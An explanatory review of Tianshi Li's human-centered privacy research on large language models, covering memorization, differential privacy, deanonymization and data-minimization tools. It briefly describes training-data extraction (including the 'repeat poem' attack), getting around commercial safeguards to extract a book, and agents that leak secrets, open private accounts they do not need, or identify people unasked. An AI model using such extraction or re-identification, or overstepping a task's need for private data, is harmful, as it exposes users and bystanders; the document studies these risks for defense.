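# Tianshi Li's agenda for human-centered privacy research on large language models

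## Why Li argues for studying people as well as models

Large language models (LLMs), such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are trained on very large amounts of text to produce and analyze language. They raise privacy problems because developers train them on text that contains facts about real people, and because users then type more facts about themselves and others into the finished products. Researchers have mostly approached these problems through model-centered research, which measures or changes what a model stores, reveals or infers. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University in Boston, considers that work necessary but incomplete. She argues for also doing human-centered research, which studies what people understand, want and do, and builds tools that let them act on what they understand and want.

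Li comes from human-computer interaction (HCI), the study of how people use computer systems and how to design systems around them. She earned her doctorate in HCI at Carnegie Mellon University, where Jason Hong advised her, according to the Rising Stars profile *Tianshi Li*. Her early work, described in Khoury College's *Tianshi Li*, gave app developers tools for handling personal data properly. She now directs the PEACH Lab (Privacy-Enabling AI and Computer-Human Interaction) at Northeastern, which states her position that AI privacy needs both approaches that "improve the models" and approaches that "empower people".

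### What model-centered research can measure and guarantee

A language model memorizes part of its training data when it retains that part in a form it can reproduce. Suppose a web page in the training data lists a plumber's name and mobile number. The model has memorized the entry if, given the name, it continues with the right number. Training-data extraction means recovering memorized text by querying the model. In 2023, Milad Nasr and colleagues did this to ChatGPT by telling it to repeat the word "poem" over and over. It eventually began to output training data word for word.

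Membership inference is a more modest attack, in which the attacker already has a text and wants to know only whether the developer trained on it. This can still do harm. If a hospital has adapted a model to its patient letters, anyone who can show that a particular letter was in the training set learns that its subject was a patient there. Li's slides for an October 2024 graduate seminar, *AI Privacy*, cite work by Michael Duan and colleagues that found the attack little better than guessing against models that had been through only their main round of training. The attack does work on models trained further on a smaller, labeled set, as the hospital's might be.

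There is a strong case for concentrating on the model, and one reason is that researchers can measure these risks. The usual test gives a model the opening of a passage from its training data and compares the continuation with the real one. With this test, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues found that GPT-J-6B, an open model with six billion parameters, had memorized at least 1% of its training data. Li's slides also include their finding that, within a family of models, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a 19-percentage-point rise in memorization. Passages were easier to extract when they occurred more often in the data or when the tester supplied a longer opening. Developers can act on such findings before a product has any users, for instance by deleting duplicates from the training data.

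Some defenses also carry a mathematical guarantee. The best known is differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can influence the result of a computation. Take two training sets, D and D′, that differ in one record, and let S be any set of possible outcomes of the training procedure M. The procedure is differentially private if

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The smaller ε and δ are, the less anyone can tell from the finished model whether the record was in the training data. The bound holds against every attack that works from the model, including attacks nobody has invented yet.

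In *VaultGemma*, Sinha, Mesnard, McKenna and colleagues at Google (2025) trained a model with one billion parameters under such a bound from the start. In ordinary training, a program works out from a batch of passages how to adjust the model so that it predicts them better. The private version computes the adjustment for each passage separately, shrinks any that exceeds a set size, and adds random noise to the sum. This limits how much any one passage can change the model, and the noise hides the small change that remains. The team achieved an ε of at most 2 and a δ of about one in nine billion. Since e² is about 7.4, the presence of a given passage can make any outcome at most about 7.4 times as likely, leaving δ aside.

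The team then tested the models on roughly a million training passages, supplying 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) from each and checking whether the model reproduced the next 50. Every version of Google's Gemma models trained without differential privacy reproduced some of its training data. VaultGemma reproduced none, even when the team counted near-copies that differed by up to 10%.

Private training made VaultGemma less useful. On a trivia test it scored 11.2, against 39.8 for a Gemma 3 model of the same size and 6.0 for the old GPT-2. Sinha and colleagues estimate that it lags non-private models by roughly five years. The guarantee also covers less than the word "private" suggests, because it applies to passages of 1,024 tokens rather than to people. A document could enter the training mix up to seven times, and the team counts each copy as a separate unit. By the general rule for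 groups of records, seven copies together get an ε of 14, and e¹⁴ is about 1.2 million, which guarantees almost nothing. The test results were far better than that worst case. Still, the guarantee is weaker for someone whose home address appears on forty websites than for someone whose address appears on one.

What I would call the best argument for the model-centered approach needs no mathematics.

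A fix in the model protects everyone at once without requiring users to do anything. This includes people who have never opened a chatbot but whose web pages a developer collected without asking, and whom no settings menu could help.

### The 2024 proposal

Li, Sauvik Das of Carnegie Mellon and four co-authors argued for a wider approach in a four-page proposal, *Human-Centered Privacy Research in the Age of Large Language Models* (2024). They wrote it to convene a Special Interest Group, a discussion session, at CHI, the main HCI conference, in Honolulu that May.

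Li's argument starts from what model-centered research had already established. Models memorize training data and can infer personal facts from harmless text. For example, someone who complains about waiting for a "hook turn" probably lives in Melbourne, where drivers make that maneuver. Models are also bad at withholding confidential information, and outsiders can prompt them to ignore instructions to protect privacy. Companies were nevertheless building these models into products for health, finance and counseling, and people were confiding in them because the tools were useful and the conversation felt human. Users who wanted to be careful poorly understood how the systems worked and faced privacy settings designed to discourage them.

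Li and colleagues therefore call on HCI researchers to bring about a "paradigm shift". Instead of "solely" examining the dangers a model creates, researchers would also help people express what privacy they want and get it.

Developers usually expect one model to serve every request, but the proposal's premise is that privacy concerns are "contextualized and subjective". A woman may be glad to give a chatbot her diagnosis when she wants her test results explained, but appalled to find it in an email the chatbot drafts to her employer. A test of whether the model can reproduce its training data gives the same score in both cases.

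Ken Liu, a guest lecturer in Li's seminar, made a similar point with a list, which Li's slides reproduce under the label "expert speculation". Liu imagined asking people on the street what privacy in ChatGPT means to them. Someone who answers that OpenAI should not train on their data needs rules on data use. Someone who wants OpenAI not to know what they asked needs a way to run the model without revealing the question. Differential privacy helps someone who accepts training but does not want the model to repeat what it learned. For someone who wants to delete their data at any time, Liu's remedies range from "unlearning" (making a trained model forget) to a placebo delete button. The placebo illustrates a danger for human-centered research, because a study that measures only whether users feel in control could rate the button highly even though it deletes nothing. Another slide asks students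 to debate the difference between feeling private and being private.

Li and colleagues divide the research into four areas, with eleven example questions. In the area on users' challenges, they ask which risks people perceive and how closely these match the known risks. They also ask whether training on scraped web pages changes what people are willing to post anywhere online, and what happens to trust between friends or colleagues when one of them pastes the other's emails into ChatGPT.

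Interface design matters because an LLM is often hard to notice. It may complete a programmer's line of code or summarize a Zoom meeting, and the company behind the product may be sending the text to another company that hosts the model. One user thought GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, was safer than ChatGPT because they mistakenly believed it ran entirely on their own machine. The authors want to know how such designs shape people's mental models, meaning their understanding of how a system works, and whether voice and video will lead people to disclose even more.

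They identify two uses for privacy-management tools: helping users remove personal data from what they type, and helping them spot it in what the model writes. People already remove this data by hand, but doing so is tedious and easy to forget. Some requests, such as those for personal counseling, make little sense without the sensitive details.

The last area covers issues beyond individual users, where privacy can conflict with other goals. A company that monitors its model for use in writing fake news or mounting cyberattacks has to look at what users type. Publishers want writers to declare their use of AI, but some users fear being found out. The authors also ask how regulators could encourage better systems, and whether programmers who rely on LLM-written code will handle other people's data worse.

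### Memorization from both sides

The proposal uses memorization as its example. Carlini's experiments show that memorization increases with model size and with repetition in the training data. Interviews with ChatGPT users found that people worry about it most when they ask the chatbot to revise original writing, such as a novel or a research paper, because they fear someone will take their ideas. According to Li and colleagues, a model developer can use the experiments to estimate the general level of risk, and an interface designer can use the interviews to decide when a warning is worth the interruption.

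The interview evidence is thinner than that summary implies. *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* (Zhang, Jia, Lee and colleagues, 2024), which Li co-wrote, had 19 participants, and three of them raised the theft of ideas. One feared that ChatGPT would pass off her fiction as its own, and another that it would show other people parts of a paper still under review. The third feared that OpenAI's staff would read and steal a business idea, which would not involve memorization. A fourth participant willingly shared unpublished work. Interviews on this scale can reveal a worry and what triggers it, but designers cannot use them to estimate how many users share it.

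The two findings also suggest different levels of concern. Repetition drives memorization, and an unpublished chapter is rarely repeated, so users may worry most where a verbatim leak is unlikely. A novelist who pastes in ten drafts of the same chapter, though, creates that repetition herself if the company trains on her chats. Designers need both kinds of research to write a sensible warning, which would say that a leak is unlikely but would be harmful. With only the experiments, they might skip the warning, and with only the interviews, they might overstate the danger.

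The authors say in their conclusion that they want to "complement" model-centered work, so their phrase "paradigm shift" is not a call to abandon it. They object to relying "solely" on that work. The contrast they draw in 2024 is between research methods, not between memorization and neglected risks. Their abstract already counts attribute inference, the kind of deduction in the hook-turn example, among the topics of model-centered research, and their main example of what interviews can add is about memorization itself. The claim that researchers study the wrong risks is a separate one, and Li took it up with Niloofar Mireshghallah in a position paper that Li's home page, *Tianshi Li*, announced in October 2025.

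### From CHI to the model builders

Only the proposal documents the CHI session; no report of what the participants concluded appears to exist. Li continued to make the argument elsewhere. In September 2024, according to her home page, she spoke to the Google team behind the Gboard phone keyboard on "Navigating Privacy in the Age of LLMs: A Human-Centered Perspective", and received a $50,000 gift from Google to design privacy protection for text entry. Her claim for the practical value of interviews is modest. She told Millar (2024), in *Khoury researchers showcase record 28 works at CHI 2024*, that ChatGPT had recently added a "Temporary Chat" feature of the kind her interviewees had asked for, but she did not say that OpenAI got the idea from them.

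In her October 2024 seminar slides, Li teaches extraction, membership inference and attacks on deployed models before turning to the interviews. Some of the strongest claims, such as that industry self-regulation is unlikely to work, appear in slides that summarize course material on responsible AI, so they are not reliable evidence of Li's own views.

She then co-chaired a workshop on Human-Centered AI Privacy and Security (HAIPS) with Das, Toby Jia-Jun Li and Yaxing Yao, held on 17 October 2025 alongside CCS, a leading computer security conference. The call for papers covered much the same topics as the CHI proposal: mental models, usable protections, AI agents that act on a user's behalf, practitioners and the law.

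Two of the accepted papers test Li's premise. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Privacy Evaluation?* compared the privacy ratings of 13 LLMs with those of 677 people. The people often disagreed about how sensitive a text was, as one would expect if privacy is subjective. Yet the models predicted the overall human view well, so a model can learn the average view without matching each person's. *Towards Aligning Personalized AI Agents with Users' Privacy Preference* won a distinguished paper award at HAIPS for arguing that user control suits passive tools but fails with agents, which should instead learn each person's preferences from feedback. This conflicts with part of the 2024 agenda, because it would move much of the work back into the model, with human-centered research defining what the model should aim for.

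The second workshop was scheduled for 9 October 2026 in San Francisco at COLM, a conference on language modeling. Infosec Conferences' *Human-Centered Privacy and Security for Language Models (HAIPS) 2026* (2026) listed an expected attendance of 51 to 100. Over two and a half years, the organizers had moved from addressing HCI researchers to addressing security researchers and then the people who build the models.

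Other researchers have begun to cite the proposal, though so far they mostly just acknowledge it. In *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, a long survey from Stanford, Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) accept that privacy risks include "human-centered factors" and credit Li's group with the call to study mental models and give users back ownership of their data. They do this in one sentence, and most of the survey's pages on privacy cover attacks, data cleaning, consent and technical defenses.

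*LLM-CEG* (2026), a paper on auditing models for privacy, goes further by making ε adjustable, so that clinicians and patients can choose a level of risk instead of accepting a default. But a patient who picks an ε of 8 instead of 2 raises the bound from a factor of about 7 to about 3,000, and in standard differentially private training one value covers everybody in the data. Someone would still have to find out whether patients understand the choice, and whose answer should count when they disagree.

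## Whether privacy research studies the risks that matter most

Mireshghallah and Li (2025) argue in *Position: Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* that researchers have put too much effort into studying how models repeat training data and too little into the other ways LLMs expose people. Their claim is about kinds of risk, whereas the 2024 proposal was about methods.

### Five kinds of incident

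Li and Niloofar Mireshghallah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon, sort incidents by how the information gets out. In training-data leakage, a model reproduces text from its training data, such as the plumber's number in the earlier example. Direct chat leakage happens when outsiders get access to stored conversations, perhaps through a breach, a court order or a badly designed sharing button. Context leakage happens when an LLM agent, which uses tools and accounts on someone's behalf, passes on information it finds in them.

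In the remaining two kinds, someone uses a model to find out about other people. Attribute inference means deducing personal details from texts or photographs, as in the hook-turn example. Attribute aggregation means gathering scattered facts into a profile. In one example of aggregation, ChatGPT found the name of someone's cat in a comment in a web page's code, and some websites ask for a pet's name before they reset a password.

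| Kind of incident | Whose information | Role of the model | Share of papers | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-data leakage | Users, and bystanders with public data | Data store | 48.4% | 640 |
| Direct chat leakage | Users | Not directly involved | 43.6% | 576 |
| Context leakage | Users | Autonomous agent | 2.0% | 26 |
| Attribute inference | Bystanders | Inference engine | 5.8% | 77 |
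| Attribute aggregation | Bystanders with public data | Search engine | 0.2% | 3 |

The second column seems too narrow in places. An inbox contains other people's messages, so an agent that leaks it exposes those people too. A breach of stored chats does the same if users have pasted in their friends' emails.

### What the count of papers can support

The numbers in the table come from papers at eight conferences between 2016 and 2025: ICML, ICLR and NeurIPS in machine learning, ACL and EMNLP in language processing, and USENIX Security, IEEE S&P and CCS in computer security. Mireshghallah and Li used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, to identify 1,322 papers on privacy in modern machine learning and match each to a kind of incident. Training-data leakage and direct chat leakage together accounted for 92% of the papers. The other three kinds made up 4.4% of the papers at the machine-learning conferences,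 13.4% at the security conferences and 20% at the language conferences. Mireshghallah and Li call the focus on training-data leakage "a significant misallocation of research effort relative to real-world threats".

They left out the HCI conferences, including CHI, where Li presented her own interviews with ChatGPT users. That is reasonable if the complaint is about technical fields, and they acknowledge that human-centered work tends to appear elsewhere. They also pooled ten years of papers, and for most of that period hardly anyone could have written about LLM agents or what they can find. ChatGPT came out in late 2022, and Deep Research, its search agent that found the cat, came out in 2025.

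The labels are a bigger problem. The paper's description of direct chat leakage covers breaches, misleading consent and court orders, but the 576 papers in that category are mostly about federated learning (training a model across many devices without collecting the raw data), computing on encrypted data, and similar techniques. Mireshghallah and Li say that this work does little about consent or legal risk while companies keep collecting chats centrally. If anything, this helps their case, since it adds consent to the neglected subjects. But it also means that the shares show which techniques researchers prefer, and only loosely which risks they study. The training-data category likewise includes attacks that copy a company's model, which need not expose anyone's personal data.

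To check the labels, the authors compared GPT-4.1's answers with a human's on 50 of the papers and found 96% agreement. A random sample of 50 would include about one paper on context leakage and, nine times out of ten, none on aggregation, so the check provides almost no evidence about the smallest categories. A 4% error rate across the whole collection would mean about 53 wrong labels, nearly twice the 29 papers in those two categories combined. The true number of aggregation papers could be well above three. But even 20 would be only 1.5% of the total, so the overall distribution is probably about right.

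The count of papers cannot establish that research effort is misallocated, because that depends on how much harm each kind of incident does and what one more paper would achieve. The 640 papers on training-data leakage may have used up the easy gains, or they may have produced tools that will make the next one useful. Mireshghallah and Li concede in their abstract that current technical approaches "offer little traction" on the neglected harms, which might itself lead technical researchers to write fewer papers about them. They attribute the imbalance to the large communities that have grown up around particular techniques. In Help Net Security's *Most AI privacy research looks the wrong way*, Mireshghallah adds that technologists often dismiss work on human factors as "non-technical". Both explanations are plausible, but both could be true even if memorization were the worst risk.

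### Is memorization overrated?

The claim about memorization is narrower than the paper's title suggests. Mireshghallah and Li call verbatim repetition of pre-training data "overrated", especially for passages that occurred fewer than four times. In pre-training, the main round of training, a model usually goes through a vast collection of mostly public text only once or a few times, so it should retain little about any one person. By contrast, the 2025 survey *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* treats memorization as a "critical vulnerability".

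One of the arguments for "overrated" contradicts the source it cites. Mireshghallah and Li write that models memorize less late in training, as their command of language improves, and cite *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yang and Potts, 2024). Huang's team did find that a model needs a fair amount of repetition before it memorizes a passage, which supports Mireshghallah and Li. But they also found that versions of a model from later in training were more likely to memorize, even when the passage was unlike the rest of the training data.

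Better support came out after the position paper. If the text before an email address includes its owner's name, a model may guess the address from the usual firstname.lastname pattern without having memorized it. In *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how much each prompt revealed about the answer. Their largest model, with 13 billion parameters, completed 1.08% of email addresses and 0.23% of phone numbers correctly. Many of the phone numbers followed a nearly identical one, such as a fax number. When the team excluded such hints, the success rate fell to almost zero in all 32 languages they tested. A correct guess still exposes the person, but through inference rather than memorization, and Li wants more research on inference.

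What a model can leak also differs from what it leaks in ordinary use. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, tested three open models whose entire training data they could search. When they prompted the models with the opening of a training document, between 14 and 52 of every 10,000 outputs were copies at least 50 tokens long. When they used everyday sentences as prompts, at most 3 of every 10,000 were. In three of four tests with no prompt or a single common word, the models reproduced about as much training text as they did when given a document's opening, or more. Most of this text was software licenses, code and templates.

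There is also substantial evidence on the other side. In *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) gave the open model Pythia-6.9b the text that preceded 483 pieces of personal information in its training data. The model reproduced 13.6% of them exactly (about 66). Unlike Luo's team, they did not control for hints, so the model may have guessed some of the email addresses. But it also got 14% of the IP addresses right, which cannot be guessed from a name.

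In *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026), researchers sent GPT-J-6B 5,000 short prompts and collected an average of 374 real addresses from the Enron email archive in its training data. The prompts named nobody, so a hint in the prompt cannot explain this result either. The researchers checked each address against the archive because models readily invent plausible ones. Employees' addresses recur throughout such an archive, so repetition probably accounts for much of the leak.

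Both of those models are old and open. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. They recovered 95.8% of the first Harry Potter book, nearly word for word, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. They had to get around safeguards in the Claude and GPT models, but not in the other two. Most of their attempts with eleven copyrighted books yielded 10% or less. This is weak evidence about privacy, because a famous novel is very different from one person's address on one web page, but it does refute the idea that commercial safeguards reliably prevent models from revealing memorized text.

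Tests for exact copies can also miss training data that a model reproduces in altered form. In *LLMs Leak Training Data Beyond Verbatim Memorization*, Chen and Shokri (2026) estimate that the usual audits leave about 90% of partially memorized training data unexamined. In *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) built a filter that blocked every exact copy but still let training data through in slightly altered form.

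"Overrated" therefore seems right for someone whose details appear once or twice on the web and who worries that a chatbot will reveal them to a stranger, but it is wrong for text that many pages repeat. Most of these tests also prompt the model with the words around the secret, which an attacker would usually find on the same page as the secret. The model adds a new danger mainly when that page has disappeared or was never public.

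This is why the paper's exception for fine-tuning matters. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller collection, such as the hospital's patient letters, often with many passes over the same text. Mireshghallah and Li cite a study in which fine-tuning raised memorization from 0–5% to 60–75%, and they call the risk real and "understudied". But their count does not separate fine-tuning from pre-training, so the 48.4% they call misallocated includes some of the research they want more of.

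*Rethinking the Role of Verbatim Memorization in LLM Privacy* examines how much fine-tuned models leak in conversation. It describes training models on invented biographies and then trying to extract the details. Models that had memorized the text better did not necessarily reveal more in chat.

### People who never used the model

Li considers aggregation potentially the most dangerous of the neglected risks because it lets people with no technical skill carry out surveillance, according to Northeastern University's *The five crucial ways LLMs can endanger your privacy*. Their targets may never have used a chatbot, and posts from years ago can be aggregated too. Li told Help Net Security that existing privacy frameworks are suited to holding institutions accountable, whereas these are "human-to-human risks".

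Models' ability to infer facts from ordinary material is well established. In *Private Attribute Inference from Images with Vision-Language Models* (2024), the best model inferred personal attributes from inconspicuous online photographs with 77.6% accuracy, and models have improved a great deal since. By April 2025, people were uploading pictures of dim bars and street corners to ChatGPT for fun to see whether it could identify the locations, and it often could.

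A larger study used data from people's own phones. For *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data*, Radway, Robert and colleagues (2026) built an app called Priva-See. The 465 Americans who installed it allowed it to read their contacts, calendar, location and a few photos. Two open models produced five inferences about each person. Participants rated 48.8% of these as accurate and another 16.7% as somewhat accurate.

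The researchers compare this with an earlier finding that large data brokers got people's age and gender right only 24.4% of the time. The comparison favors Priva-See, because the brokers had fixed questions to answer, while the app could choose what to guess and showed only its most promising guesses. Some guesses were also vague enough to fit many people. But the team had only ten photos per person and about three minutes of computing time, and a large advertising company would have far more of both.

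Many of the inferences were not only about the phone's owner. Almost a quarter concerned "you or someone close to you", 9.6% a relative or relationship and 2.2% a child. The model inferred from one calendar entry that a named person was probably having a pregnancy scan. The owners had agreed to this, but the people in their calendars had not, and only the owners could say whether the inferences were accurate or comfortable. One participant objected on others' behalf, not wanting the app to make it obvious "who in my life is in recovery".

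Participants were comfortable with 66% of the accurate inferences but only 27% of the extremely inaccurate ones. They disliked accurate inferences mainly when the subject was sensitive, and some worried about what inaccurate ones might lead to. A benchmark that measures only a model's accuracy would therefore miss part of what bothers people.

Re-identification goes a step further by linking a text to a named person. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) reran a famous case involving film ratings that Netflix had published without names. Agents did better than an older, purpose-built algorithm, recovering 79.2% of identities against its 56.0% when given the least information. In other tests, the agents sometimes identified people during tasks that did not require it. The position paper lists only malicious users as responsible for inference and aggregation,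 which now looks too narrow.

Li's own demonstration, *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026), used interviews about AI that Anthropic, the company behind Claude, published in December 2025. With ordinary AI tools and web search, Li linked six of 24 interviews with scientists to specific research publications, which in some cases singled out the interviewee. Li informed Anthropic. Differential privacy in training would not have prevented the linking, because the tools worked from the interview text and public web pages.

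Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, then ran the attack on all 1,250 interviews. It produced verifiable evidence of identity for 53, or about 4%, which is a better indication of the general risk than six scientists out of 24. The team, from Li's PEACH Lab, used those 53 to compare ways of anonymizing text. Their own method, AURA, first has a model with web search list the details that might identify the speaker. It rewrites the interview repeatedly until another model can no longer infer those details, marks the passages that had to change, and drafts several replacements for those passages alone. It then picks the draft that reveals the least, breaking ties in favor of the one that loses the least content.

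| Method | Re-identified, out of 53 | Research detail kept |
|---|---|---|
| Presidio, which removes names, dates and similar items | 26–40 | 95.6% |
| One LLM rewrite, detailed instructions | 23–33 | 96.5% |
| One LLM rewrite, minimal instructions | 11–18 | 87.0% |
| Earlier LLM anonymizer | 10–12 | 66.3% |
| AURA, with details chosen for each speaker | 0–7 | 72.0–76.1% |
| Differentially private rewriting, strictest setting | 0 | 0.0% |

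Each range covers three attacking models. The last column gives the share of facts linking speakers' backgrounds to their views that a judging model could still recover. Removing names, the usual practice, left half or more of these people identifiable. The strictest mathematical guarantee protected everyone, but only because it destroyed the text. AURA's privacy advantage came mostly from tailoring the list of details, since with a fixed list of eight attributes it left between 3 and 14 people identifiable.

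These rates apply to interviews that the team selected for being identifiable, so they are weak evidence about the average transcript. No interviewee confirmed a match. AURA does not guarantee privacy, and future models can be used on transcripts that are already published.

All of these studies measure capability. Radway's team also measured discomfort, which is closer to harm, but only among volunteers looking at results that nobody else would see. The best-documented incidents in the position paper are instead cases of direct chat leakage. More than 370,000 conversations with xAI's chatbot Grok became publicly searchable, and an open database at the Chinese company DeepSeek exposed over a million lines of logs, some containing chats. These figures count exposed records, not people harmed. The paper's evidence on aggregation is mostly anecdotal, such as complaints in April 2025 that AI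 search on the Chinese platform Weibo was revealing users' personal details.

Mireshghallah and Li recognize that misuse is hard to observe, partly because people conceal their use of AI, and stalkers have more reason than most to conceal it. Their claim that "the most pressing privacy harms lie elsewhere" is therefore a reasonable forecast based on what the tools can do and how cheaply they do it. Testing it would require records of stalking, impersonation and account theft that note whether the offender used an LLM.

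## How far users can protect their own privacy

Li wants to give people the means to act on their privacy preferences. A skeptic would answer that most people have neither the time nor the knowledge to do this well, so whoever builds the model or the product has to protect them. Li's own studies contain support for both positions.

### What ChatGPT users understood in 2023

Before the interviews described earlier, Zhang and colleagues read 200 conversations that people had shared through a browser extension called ShareGPT between December 2022 and March 2023. They found personal information in 106 of them. They had deliberately oversampled conversations in which software had flagged many personal details, so this proportion does not apply to ChatGPT as a whole. Some users pasted in whole data tables, or emails containing other people's names and phone numbers. One user set ChatGPT up as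 a therapist and revealed more with each round of advice. Some details served no purpose, such as two phone numbers left in computer code.

The 19 interviews followed in July and August 2023. People disclosed more when they thought ChatGPT could do something useful with the details, and when the interface made sharing easy. Nine were resigned to sharing personal details because they thought social media companies or government databases already had their data. People also shared more when ChatGPT seemed sympathetic. One man, who said it "wanted to know everything," shared many memories of his late brother because it kept asking.

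When asked to draw how ChatGPT produced its answers, eight participants described a kind of search engine and four described something close to magic. Only six, all with technical backgrounds, knew that a trained model composes the answer word by word. Misunderstandings about training mattered more for privacy. Eight people thought the company used their messages only to judge the quality of its answers, so they did not understand how a zip code they had typed could appear in a stranger's chat. Three participants raised memorization before the interviewers did. When the interviewers explained it to the other 16, only four became more worried. The other 12 may have been right not to worry more, since a detail typed once is unlikely to resurface, but few of them had reasoned that way.

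Still, 15 of the 19 participants had tried to protect themselves. They left out names, invented details, asked only general questions or, in one case, replaced the document names in a script with placeholders. This is good evidence that people care about their privacy, but weaker evidence that they can protect it alone. Zhang and colleagues are largely skeptical too. They write that people "quite rationally give up" on managing their privacy online, and warn against expecting much from small improvements to the controls.

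ChatGPT was less than a year old at the time, and users have had three years to learn since. A later study by Synthia Wang and colleagues suggests that one gap in their understanding remained in 2025. *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting* (Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li, 2025) summarizes the study as finding that people underestimated what models could infer from a text and often tried to prevent such inferences by paraphrasing, which does not work.

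### Help with what to leave out

If people already remove personal details by hand, software could make the job easier. In *Rescriber*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2024) built a Chrome extension that does this for ChatGPT. When the user stops typing, a language model highlights any personal details it finds. The user can replace a detail with a placeholder, generalize it or leave it alone. The model can be small enough to run on the user's own computer, so nobody else sees the unedited text.

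Suppose a father types: "Plan a day out in New York City for me and my daughter Mia, who is 6. We live at 12 Orchard Street." Rescriber should highlight the city, name, age and address. He might replace "Mia" with NAME1, change the address to "the Lower East Side", and keep the city and age. ChatGPT then plans a day for NAME1, and the extension puts "Mia" back into the answer on his screen.

In a test on 240 texts, the small model, Llama3-8B, found only 63% of the personal information, so it would miss one or two of the father's four details. It raised few false alarms, as 94% of what it flagged was personal information. GPT-4o, a much larger model that runs on OpenAI's servers, found 88%. Microsoft's Presidio, an older kind of detector, found 68% but raised many more false alarms than Llama3-8B.

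Twelve ChatGPT users tried both versions, on a prompt of their own and on one that the researchers supplied. They were satisfied with ChatGPT's answer in 84% of attempts. They removed or generalized an average of 8.0 details with GPT-4o, but only 4.1 with the small model. Yet their ratings of how much the tool reduced disclosure and eased their concerns did not differ significantly between the two versions. Twelve people are too few to rule out a difference, and some did notice omissions; one lost all trust in the tool when it missed something he expected it to catch. Still, the result raises doubts about relying on users' judgment, because they felt about as protected when they removed half as many details. All 12 had told the researchers beforehand that they had privacy concerns about ChatGPT, so the study cannot show whether less worried people would use the tool.

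One participant deleted some health information, expected a worse answer, and found that it hardly changed. Users can judge how sensitive a detail is to them, but they have little way of knowing whether the model needs it. The 2025 study by Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li measures that need. Data minimization means sharing only the personal information that a task requires, and they define it as a problem with a best answer:

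maximize Priv(τ(x; a)) subject to Util(R(F(τ(x; a)))) ≥ γ

Here x is the original prompt, and a lists whether to keep, generalize or remove each personal detail. Applying those choices gives the edited prompt τ(x; a). The model F answers this prompt, and R puts the original details back into the answer. The aim is to find the most private prompt whose answer still meets the minimum standard γ.

Their program first tests each detail separately. For the father's prompt, it would probably find that the plan is useless if the city is removed or replaced with "a large American city", so the city stays. Removing the child's age might produce a plan that includes cocktail bars, while "a young child" works well enough. The program then tries the most private combination that those tests allow: the real city, "a young child", and placeholders for the name and the address. If the answer is as good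 as before, it stops. Otherwise it restores a little information at a time, always trying the least revealing version next. The father kept his neighborhood because it seemed relevant, but the search might show that the model could plan the day without it.

The team ran the search on 315 real conversations, each with at least three kinds of personal information. With GPT-5 answering, the search could remove 85.7% of the details and generalize another 8.6%. With Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, it could remove only 19.3% and had to keep 69.7%. Stronger models are apparently better at answering without the missing details. This helps users because they usually reach the strongest models through a company's servers, where disclosure carries more risk, and can run the smallest at home.

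The figures depend on other models' judgments. GPT-4o identified the details and judged whether each answer was good enough. A smaller model judged which of two prompts revealed less. It agreed with human raters 71% of the time, or 89% on pairs where at least four-fifths of the raters agreed. The raters agreed that much on fewer than half of the pairs, so "least revealing" is an average opinion that a particular user may not share.

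The search also cannot protect users as it stands, because it has to send the original prompt to the model from which they want to withhold it. It needs the model's answer to the original to check whether an edited prompt works as well. A practical tool would have to predict the search's result on the user's own device. When the team asked nine models to make this prediction in one step, they mostly shared too much, often generalizing details that they could have removed. GPT-5 and one other reasoning model deleted details such as email addresses more often, so prediction may improve as models do. For now, Rescriber can show people what they are about to reveal, but it cannot reliably identify which details they could leave out.

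### When an agent does the sharing

These protections assume that the user types the sensitive text, but an LLM agent can find it in a calendar or inbox and share it before the user has thought about it. Removing every personal detail would not work either, because an agent has to identify the patient to book a doctor's appointment. Protecting privacy therefore requires deciding whether a particular piece of information should go to a particular person.

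Li's group approaches this through contextual integrity, a theory by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. In this theory, a flow of information is appropriate when it fits the norms of its context. Those norms depend on five parameters: the type of information, its subject, its sender, its recipient, and the transmission principle, which is the terms or method of transfer. Changing any one of them can change whether the flow is appropriate, as when a diagnosis reaches an employer instead of a doctor.

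In *PrivacyLens* (2024), Shao, Li and colleagues used the theory to build a test for agents. They collected 493 information flows that violate American privacy norms, taking them from regulations, earlier research and a survey. GPT-4 expanded each into a short story and then into a simulated task with emails, calendar entries and other records. In one, an agent has to write to John's manager, and John's calendar shows that he is talking to other companies about a new job. The researchers stopped each simulation just before the agent sent the message, had the model under test write it, and checked whether a reader could infer the secret.

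They also asked the models directly whether sharing the information would be acceptable. When instructed to protect privacy, GPT-4 answered correctly 99% of the time. Under the same instruction, 25.7% of the GPT-4 messages that completed their task leaked the secret, as did 38.7% of those from Llama-3-70B. The models could evidently identify what should not be shared, but did not always apply this when writing messages. The team built the cases to provoke leaks, so the rates do not show how often an ordinary email would contain one.

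Those models are now several generations old. A more recent experiment, *PrivacySkills* (Biéchy, Eichler and colleagues, 2026), measured something slightly different, which is how often agents open a private source they don't need. It gave five open-weight models (models that anyone can download) tasks that each required one missing fact. An agent booking a ride from the airport, for instance, needed to know the terminal. It could ask the user, look at a public flight tracker, or open the user's travel account, which also held passport details. All three sources had the same answer, yet on average the agents opened the private one in 30% of runs, and in 45% when the user was unavailable. Telling them to protect privacy reduced the 30% by about one percentage point, labeling each source by how intrusive it was reduced it by seven, and doing both reduced it by 15. Opening an account doesn't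 itself leak its contents, but it allows a later step to leak them.

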